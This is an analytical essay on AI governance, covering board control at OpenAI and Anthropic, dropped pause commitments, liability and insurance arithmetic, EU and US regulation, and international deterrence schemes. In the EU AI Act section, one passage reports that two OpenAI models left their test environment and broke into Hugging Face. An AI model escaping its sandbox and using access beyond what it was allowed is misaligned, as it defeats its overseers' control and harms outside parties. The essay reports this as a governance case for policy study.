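*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* objects instead that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders when the greater danger came from employees and suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have a stake in future profits and also provide something essential to the company. An ordinary employee may prefer a cautious company because they would lose their job if it collapsed, but an AI researcher with valuable equity gains a lot from a risky success and can easily find other work after a failure. The 2023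 dismissal had put at risk the wealth of OpenAI's staff, who in February 2024 could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

The argument fits what happened in 2023, but the chapter acknowledges that its claims about motives are speculative. Staff may also have followed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

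Anthropic's suppliers have no ordinary votes, but they can withhold money and chips. Zinner describes contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though he adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used these rights as pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale, so it could afford to delay a model for some months. A long pause would be much harder because its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, and it needs growing sales to pay for them.

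Fried, whom Fortune interviewed about OpenAI, replies on legal grounds that its directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He doubts that the present directors will do anything drastic, but says that people should judge a structure over decades and imagine less congenial successors. A future Foundation board could use powers that this one does not use. It would also have the authority to stop a single release without first firing the chief executive, and staff are less likely to resign over a three-month delay than over the loss of their leader. However, these powers help only if the right directors are in place before a dangerous model is ready.

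The Harvard chapter considers changing what employees and investors are paid for. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But this requires someone to measure safety, and a grant that pays out after three years gives staff little reason to prevent a danger that appears after ten. Another idea is a bond that the company must repay only if it abandons its social purpose. This would raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, who would then need less equity, but few investors want to lend on those terms. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

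Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were the chief executive of a drug company and a former White House official. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing its committee, but the committee would still need reliable information and the power to act on it.

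### Internal and external checks

Hendrycks uses the term "assurance" for the checks that show whether a company's governance works. Within the company, he recommends clear reporting lines and, as in the 2023 overview, an audit team that is independent of senior management and answers to the board. The team can't block a model, but it can give the directors grounds to intervene by telling them that a safety test was too short or that managers ignored the result. OpenAI's board complained in 2023 that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its work. An audit team might have given the board another source of information and better evidence to show the staff.

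External assurance includes outside audits, red teams and published reports on each model. Some companies also pay people who report vulnerabilities. Outsiders usually cannot stop a release, but they can warn the board, customers or the authorities. They depend on the company for access, and the company often chooses and pays them.

AI companies vary widely in what they publish voluntarily. The Hamburg slides contrast Microsoft, which publishes an annual report on responsible AI and had an outside body certify its management of one product, with Meta, which publishes almost nothing of the kind. Microsoft's internal reviewers have received more than 900 higher-risk cases, some of which reached the chief executive. Microsoft therefore has a working procedure, but the figure doesn't measure how often it stopped a product. No rule requires executives to personally certify a public company's voluntary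 safety report, as they must its annual financial report.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the link between internal and external checks. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

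A company needs to protect some secrets, including details that would help attackers or rivals, and the public accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, the case is a problem for external assurance, because evaluators learn a great deal from the staff who work with them. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If other employees now tell METR or their own managers less, the board's safety committee will have less information when it decides whether to halt a release.

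### Promises to pause

The last safeguard is a company's own promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Such a promise is useful because the company makes it before knowing which product, and how much revenue, it would have to delay.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited the decision in a public statement against the company that November. The argument for dropping them is that pausing alone might only let less careful competitors take the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. It would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to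 its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI.

This argument is serious because one company's pause does not remove the danger from the others. But a company that needed to pause was always going to have competitors, so a promise that depends on their cooperation gives much less protection. The change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is harder to abandon because an outside party can object. Some states now require companies to follow their published safety plans, but the companies still write those plans.

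The February decision did not fully test Anthropic's trust. Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only on 14 April, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's development. Those directors could have pressed Anthropic to restore the promise, but it had not done so by the time of the October prospectus.

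## National standards, regulation and liability

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. A government can impose rules that a company cannot drop, and can also tax the company or buy it. Hendrycks thinks a government may need several of these tools at once because each fails in a different way.

### How a standard becomes binding

Bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish standards, which are written descriptions of good practice. A standard for AI safety could cover a model's whole life cycle. Before training, the developer would compare its plan with evidence from similar training runs. During training, the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and decide whether to continue. After release, the developer might allow only structured access to a very powerful model.

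Companies can ignore a standard until doing so has consequences. A legislature or agency can require compliance with a named standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A government can also refuse contracts and grants to companies that don't comply. In court, a company may be able to defend itself by showing that it followed the standard.

Hendrycks warns that American standard-setters work largely by consensus and defer to industry experts, so their standards may favour industry. The problem is worse because companies can cite compliance with a standard as a defence in court. If companies write an undemanding test for biological weapons risk, a company that passes it can defend itself against a lawsuit better than it could with no standard at all.

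Regulations are binding from the start. In the United States and Britain, the legislature often passes a law with broad aims and leaves an agency to write and enforce the detailed rules. The agency can hire specialists and update a technical rule without a new statute, while the legislature keeps control of the agency's budget and powers. Delegating this way has been harder in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would now have to say plainly what an AI regulator may do.

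### A design for regulating frontier models

Hendrycks describes regulation in general terms. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues worked out what it might look like for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought these models needed special treatment because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and models spread quickly. For example, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites.

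Anderljung and colleagues' design needs safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. They suggested that regulators could require reports, order audits and protect whistleblowers. For compliance, they considered voluntary certification, which they thought insufficient by itself, and a supervisory authority that could publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market.

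Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences. Unlike a fine, which comes after a company has broken a rule, a licence lets the regulator refuse permission beforehand, as with new medicines. They suggested that developers might need a licence to train a model as well as to release it, since thieves could steal the model before release or the company could use it internally. There is a precedent in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights. The paper reserves licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules can't control.

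What a developer may do with a finished model would depend on a risk assessment:

| Result of the assessment | Response |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if people later enhance the model | Release with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who can obtain the weights |
| Some uses are dangerous and others safe | Release with safeguards such as identity checks and banned uses |
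| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably remove | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

The scheme depends on good assessment, and the tests available in 2023 were immature. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were more standardised, more objective and better at revealing dangerous abilities. They also worried that governments might act too early and lock in poor rules, or burden the safety research that the rules were meant to encourage.

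### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it serves a small group, usually the industry it oversees, instead of the public. Hendrycks writes that companies can capture a regulator by supporting friendly politicians, influencing appointments, supplying biased advice, befriending officials and offering jobs to those who have been lenient. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

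Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can join companies they regulated, staff rotation between roles, independent expertise and consultation with many interest groups. But an engineer who can't return to industry for two years may never take the government job, and a regulator without engineers has to rely on what companies tell it.

The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose products the proposed rules would cover. Their knowledge was useful, and many of the other authors worked at universities or research institutes. But their employers could benefit from licensing, because a company with a large legal department can obtain a licence more easily than a small competitor can. The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen established companies, and proposes subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

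### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. Since 2 August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, share information with companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also test those models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

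These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are ready, and those that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way. Passing the law before the standards are written is quick, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever drafts the details.

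The European Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to fix problems and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

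This makes the AI Office a supervisory authority of the kind Anderljung and colleagues described, not a licensing body. Companies can release models without its permission, so the Office has to notice problems and act on them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

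One incident had already shown how much the EU depends on companies for information. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The AI Office now accepts reports from whistleblowers and complaints from the public and from businesses that build on the models.

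The EU's AI regulator is also short of people. Its model evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They can send questions to every major developer, but they can't also test every frontier model closely. Hendrycks warns about this kind of under-resourcing, which can weaken a regulator even when no industry has captured it.

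The enforcement date for general-purpose models has not changed, although models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. National authorities will enforce many of those rules, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was.

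### What liability can and cannot cover

Even without a well-staffed agency, the threat of lawsuits gives a company a financial reason to prevent its model from causing harm. Under negligence, victims must show that the company was careless and that its carelessness hurt them. This is hard when nobody has agreed how much testing a careful AI company would do. Under strict liability, which American and British law applies to some defective products, victims don't have to show carelessness. They still have to connect the harm to the product, and courts may disagree about whether a model is a product or what makes it defective. Hendrycks suggests that legislators settle such questions in advance.

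Strict liability would not solve the problem of size. Hendrycks imagines a pandemic, made with the help of AI, that kills 1 person in 100. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is 82 million deaths. If a court valued each at $1 million, a figure assumed here only for the arithmetic, the damages would be:

82 million × $1 million = $82 trillion

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, so the damages would be about 47 times the company's value. If the victims' families could take over Anthropic and sell it at that price, they would receive about $21,000 for each death. In practice they would get much less, because few investors would want a company that had just caused a pandemic. Even at $100,000 per death, the damages would be almost five times the company's value.

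The shortfall also weakens the incentive to be careful. A safety measure that lowered the chance of this pandemic by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $82 billion to society, but only $1.75 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the measure cost $5 billion, the shareholders would be better off without it. Liability works reasonably well for smaller disasters. At $1 million per death, Anthropic's whole value would cover about 1.75 million deaths, or roughly 1 person in 4,700.

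Another problem Hendrycks raises is that the prospect of damages will not deter a developer who is sure its model is safe. People also cannot easily sue before the harm occurs. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about lawsuits to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though executives at the leading companies say their technology could threaten humanity.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

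The usual remedy for defendants who can't pay damages is to make them buy insurance, as drivers must. For AI, a clear advantage of insurance is that developers have to pay premiums before any accident, even if they don't believe in the danger. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer and charge less if its safety is good.

Insurance would not work for the pandemic, however. If a company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it in a given year, the premium would need to be at least $82 billion a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $8.2 billion. Nobody has a claims record that shows which probability is closer to the truth. Whatever the premium, no insurer could pay the $82 trillion claim, which is about two-thirds of the world's annual economic output. Because an insurer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, it has little reason to charge for the part it can't pay, so the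 company would still have too little incentive to be careful.

Car insurance works because accidents are common, mostly small and largely unrelated, so many drivers' premiums can pay for the crashes of a few. But a failure in one widely used AI model could affect everyone at once. Compulsory cover of, say, $10 billion would still be useful for a serious cyberattack. Above that limit, the state would have to pay or leave victims uncompensated. The United States has a similar arrangement for nuclear power. Each reactor owner buys private insurance, all owners share the costs above that, and Congress decides how to handle any that remain. For AI, a public guarantee would protect victims but leave taxpayers with the largest risks, so the government would need to regulate to prevent them.

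### Taxes and public ownership

A targeted tax raises money without a court having to find anyone at fault. Hendrycks's example is the Superfund, an American programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites and gets money from taxes on chemicals. A similar tax on AI could pay for safety research or disaster relief. But a tax on sales or computing power charges careful and careless companies at the same rate, so it does little to make any of them safer. It also needs lasting political support. The original Superfund taxes expired in 1995, and Congress did not restore the one on chemicals until 2021.

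Hendrycks also discusses taxes as a way to share the wealth from AI. An American employer pays 7.65% of most salaries in payroll tax, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. If software replaces the worker, the employer no longer owes that tax. A tax on AI could remove this tax advantage and replace the lost revenue, though companies with large AI profits could spend some of them lobbying against it.

Under public ownership, the government takes both the profits and the risks. Hendrycks compares AI to electricity, where one large network is cheaper than several, and mentions EDF, the French state's nuclear power company. A government that owned an AI developer could delay a model without worrying about the share price. Buying a developer would be expensive. A 51% stake in Anthropic would have cost about $890 billion at its first-day price.

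State ownership doesn't guarantee caution. The Soviet state, for example, owned the reactor at Chernobyl. Officials may want a powerful model for the military or for prestige, and a government is in a poor position to regulate itself. Public ownership would also increase the danger of top-down misuse.

### Resilience and the security of model weights

These tools are aimed mainly at developers within a government's reach. Resilience means making society harder to damage, whoever built the AI. Governments can fund research on defences, work with companies to install them, or require the owners of power grids and other infrastructure to install them. Hendrycks suggests AI that finds and patches security flaws in software, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and "AI watchdogs" that look for dangerous activity by other AI systems. He also wants companies that make DNA to order to check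 for dangerous sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend.

The 2022 course covered much of this under systemic safety, including AI for cyberdefence. The textbook adds the question of how governments could get people to use it. The main weakness of resilience is that attackers can choose a target nobody has defended. Some defences also create risks, since a program that finds security holes is equally useful to attackers, and watchdogs that examine people's data threaten their privacy.

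Hendrycks gives particular attention to the theft of model weights. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Attackers might exploit faulty software, trick employees into giving up passwords, bribe them, get a spy hired or attack a supplier. Researchers have recovered parts of some OpenAI models by sending ordinary requests to the company's public service.

A company can limit who has access to a model's weights, hire outsiders to attempt a break-in, and use several layers of protection. Hendrycks thinks these steps would probably not stop a determined government, and that stopping one might require specially designed hardware and buildings. Staff may also bypass security that slows their work. A state can help by providing expertise or by requiring strong security by law. Theft matters to every regulator because licences and release bans do not constrain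 someone who steals the weights.

### The federal position in the United States

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, but Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

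The administration settled the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A watchdog group then sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as Law360 reports in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a list of a model's most dangerous abilities could help attackers. Secrecy about the framework itself is harder to justify, because outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers are strict or have simply accepted what the companies told them.

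Much of the argument in Washington is about pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. Several states, including California and New York, have their own laws on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to override these laws.

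Bills in 2026 combined pre-emption of state laws with federal duties for developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

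On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Its requirements for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill that would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

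A single national rule would spare companies from following up to fifty different ones, and a model released in one state is soon available in every state. But federal pre-emption of state laws makes people safer only if the federal rule is at least as strong as the laws it replaces. A three-year ban on state laws in return for disclosure could fail that test. A federal power to block dangerous models, with the staff to use it, would probably pass, since no state could easily block a model nationwide. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, though companies would still face different rules.

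The Justice Department has also filed a court statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against a Minnesota law, as Raw Story reports in *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The law bans AI tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the ban violates free speech, and it offers little guidance on laws about catastrophic risk. xAI appealed.

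In November the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Prosecuting people who misuse AI is compatible with opposing state regulation of the companies that make it, and together the two policies put most of the legal pressure on users.

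### Restraint and "not falling behind"

After discussing how to restrain AI companies, Hendrycks argues in a section called "Not Falling Behind" that if careful countries slow down, reckless ones may take the lead. He suggests attracting foreign researchers, gathering intelligence on rivals' progress, protecting model weights and restricting exports of AI chips. He also warns that treating AI as a contest can provoke rivals and become an excuse to neglect safety. He doesn't say how much of its lead a country should give up for a given gain in safety.

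Some of his proposals avoid the conflict. Better security keeps a model away from both terrorists and foreign competitors. Good intelligence can show that a rival is further behind than politicians fear, which makes caution easier to defend. Rules on sales are less of a handicap than they may seem, because they can apply to foreign companies too. The EU's rules cover any provider that offers a model in Europe, so a Chinese or American developer gains no advantage there over a European one.

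If a country has any lead, short delays reduce it only slightly. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, and the loss need not grow with each model, since a company can train its next model while officials test the previous one. A long halt to training, however, would bind domestic companies and leave foreign ones free to catch up.

In 2026, American AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already illegally agreed to slow down, CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

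It is reasonable to be suspicious when companies agree to produce less, because such agreements can also raise prices and protect the companies' position. But antitrust law therefore makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down, which Anthropic says it will not do alone. A law could require every developer in the country to slow down on terms set by legislators, without a private agreement between companies. Developers abroad could continue unless their own governments imposed similar limits.

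## International coordination

Hendrycks wants international agreements partly because one country's limits do not bind developers abroad, and because people worldwide will use a model built in the United States and may be harmed by its failures. He also worries that, without common standards, countries will weaken their rules to keep up with less careful countries. But he finds few convincing examples of major powers agreeing to limit a technology that had no military substitute.

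### Stages and techniques

Hendrycks divides international governance into four stages. First, someone has to persuade governments that a problem needs joint action. Scientists did this for the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and CAIS tried to do it for AI with its 2023 statement on extinction risk. Governments then agree on a policy, carry it out, and monitor compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each country bans the weapons in its own law, and an international organisation inspects the sites that countries declare.

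He also lists six techniques, here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Technique | Example | Usual cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969 | Other countries trust the promise less next time |
| Norms and standards | An expectation that no country uses nuclear weapons first | Damage to reputation |
| Talks between countries | The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the size of their nuclear arsenals | The other side may walk out |
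| Summits and forums | Governments announce joint climate goals | Public criticism |
| International organisations | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites | An official finding against the country |
| Treaties | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Penalties, if the other members agree on them |

Hendrycks credits Nixon's decision with helping to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He doesn't mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. A treaty is therefore not always stronger than a norm, especially if nobody can check who is complying.

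### Four questions about a technology

To work out what kind of agreement AI needs, Hendrycks asks whether the technology favours attack or defence, whether countries can verify compliance, whether a single breach would be catastrophic, and whether anyone can control production.

If defenders can use AI to stop harmful AI, countries mainly need to share good defences. Otherwise, countries have to limit who builds or uses the dangerous systems.

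How much a country can safely promise depends on how well it can verify that other countries are keeping their promises. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Inspectors would also need to know which tests show that a model is safe, and Hendrycks thinks nobody knows this yet. He hopes that mechanisms built into AI chips might help. Until countries can verify a limit on AI, they are likely to accept only limits they would want to keep anyway.

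The cost of a breach determines how strict the agreement must be. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty and each has a 2% chance of breaking it in any year. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody breaks it for ten years is:

0.98^(10 × 10) ≈ 0.13

There is then an 87% chance of at least one breach. This might be acceptable for a trade treaty, where other members can punish the offender afterwards and many agreements allow temporary exemptions, but not if one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe. A treaty banning such runs would have to make breaches almost impossible, and countries are less willing to sign strict treaties.

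Which countries need to sign an agreement depends on who controls chip production. If only three countries could make the necessary chips and they refused to supply others, the chance of a breach in the same example would fall to 45%. Hendrycks imagines an extreme case in which the United States controls all the compute needed for AI and can impose its rules on the whole world. This would need far less diplomacy, but other countries would have to trust the United States to follow its own rules.

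### Does AI favour the attacker?

Hendrycks expects AI to favour attack over defence. He writes that military technologies usually do, and that causing harm is usually easier than preventing it. He thinks an AI that makes it easy to engineer a pandemic is much more likely to exist than one that can defend against pandemics comprehensively. He also quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. When asked how to find a nuclear weapon smuggled into New York in a crate, Oppenheimer answered "with a screwdriver", meaning that someone would have to open the crates.

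New military technology has not always favoured attack. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders hold their trenches against much larger attacking forces. Nuclear weapons do favour attack in Oppenheimer's sense, but nuclear powers have avoided using them against one another because the victim could retaliate. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to prevent such retaliation. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite a devastating reply.

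In software, defenders have advantages. They can examine their own code before attackers see it, and one patch can protect millions of machines. Attackers do better against power stations and hospitals, whose owners may take months to install a patch. The pandemic example remains strong because vaccines take a long time to make. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects biology to be too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains, but that complexity would slow the development of vaccines as well as weapons.

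Hendrycks has since put the claim more cautiously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that AI is often but not always offence-dominant. This version is easier to defend, but it no longer supports one regime for all AI. It supports strict international limits on models that can help design pathogens, and much lighter limits where defenders can keep up.

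### Certifying countries instead of companies

For civilian AI, Hendrycks relies on *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them.

The model for international coordination is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have similar policies, so a government that neglects air safety puts its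 airlines' business at risk. In 2021, for example, the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until Mexico regained the rating more than two years later.

Trager and colleagues would enforce AI standards in the same way. Certified countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them chips. The organisation could make such laws a condition of certification. Normally, countries have to agree to punish an offender, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and countries would have to agree among themselves to avoid it.

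This arrangement also helps protect secrets, because national regulators would deal with the companies and foreign inspectors would not need to examine the most advanced models. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

AI is harder to regulate than aviation for two reasons. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it, but anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controls on software would have to improve. Aviation regulators can also use decades of accident investigations to judge which standards work, and AI regulators have nothing comparable.

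The United States would be a problem too. It has no general federal law on frontier models, so the organisation would have no federal regulator to certify. Other countries could then shut out American AI, but they would lose access to many of the best models. The plan would work much better against a small country with lax rules than against the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

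Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because companies do most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also think arms control is slow and often fails, and that experience with civilian rules could later help with military ones. But the same model can have both civilian and military uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that laws on AI often exempt defence and national security, as the EU AI Act does for systems sold exclusively for those purposes. A country could therefore be certified for good civilian regulation while its army used AI under rules that outsiders could not read.

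### Three options for military AI

Hendrycks offers three ways to govern AI that armed forces build or use.

**Nonproliferation with norms of use.** Countries that have dangerous AI would stop it from spreading and agree on how not to use it, as nuclear powers did in the Cold War. Hendrycks objects that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from more, but a country with advanced AI may keep gaining from better AI, so the leading countries would still race one another. Norms are also harder to define for a general technology, because countries would have to decide which of an AI system's many abilities to prohibit, whereas everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon.

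**Verification.** Many governments might limit their own military AI if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same. Hendrycks objects that inspectors might need the right to enter any site in a country, and he doubts inspections could work if the authorities resisted. Even weaker powers can violate arms agreements. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

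Under a monopoly, one organisation would control the largest computing projects, so it would have no rivals to race. Market forces could produce a monopoly, or countries could create one together. Hendrycks objects that the organisation would need the right mission, and that keeping it to that mission would be difficult. He thinks that if this worked, it would be a much easier route to safe AI than verification and agreements.

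The last judgement is too favourable. Countries would have to trust the monopoly not to use its power against them, which is the danger of top-down misuse that Hendrycks describes earlier in the chapter. They would also need to verify that nobody was running a secret competitor, so inspection would still be difficult. His example of an agreed monopoly is a "CERN for AI", but CERN does not stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that would pool computing power and draw researchers away from private laboratories without closing them. That would be a useful public institution, but it would not end the race.

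### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025, less than a year after the chapter went online, proposes an option the chapter does not include. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and considers what a country would do if a rival were about to build it.

Suppose the United States is building an AI system far more powerful than China's. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they might use it to invent weapons that leave China defenceless. Either way, China has a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. If each government knows this, neither should try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction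 (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying a data centre.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would by default deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, and that governments should make this deterrence more stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate, agree on escalating responses, starting with mild ones, and eventually inspect one another's data centres. The strategy also includes nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and competitiveness, so that the United States doesn't fall behind.

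The 2025 paper keeps two of the chapter's military options but changes their roles. Nonproliferation is now mainly a defence against terrorists, and deterrence is supposed to restrain the great powers, which Hendrycks had found nonproliferation did not do. He had also warned in the textbook that countries might be unable to deter dangerous uses of AI until they could verify what AI systems do. The paper instead starts with deterrence based on spying, and relies on the fear of sabotage to persuade countries to accept inspections later.

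Hendrycks and colleagues reject one country's bid for monopoly because rivals would try to stop it. Hendrycks had called monopoly the easier route to safety, and now treats its most likely form as a cause of war. This is only a partial reversal, because the chapter also considered a monopoly that several countries create together.

### Would the threat work?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence. It points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a country could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

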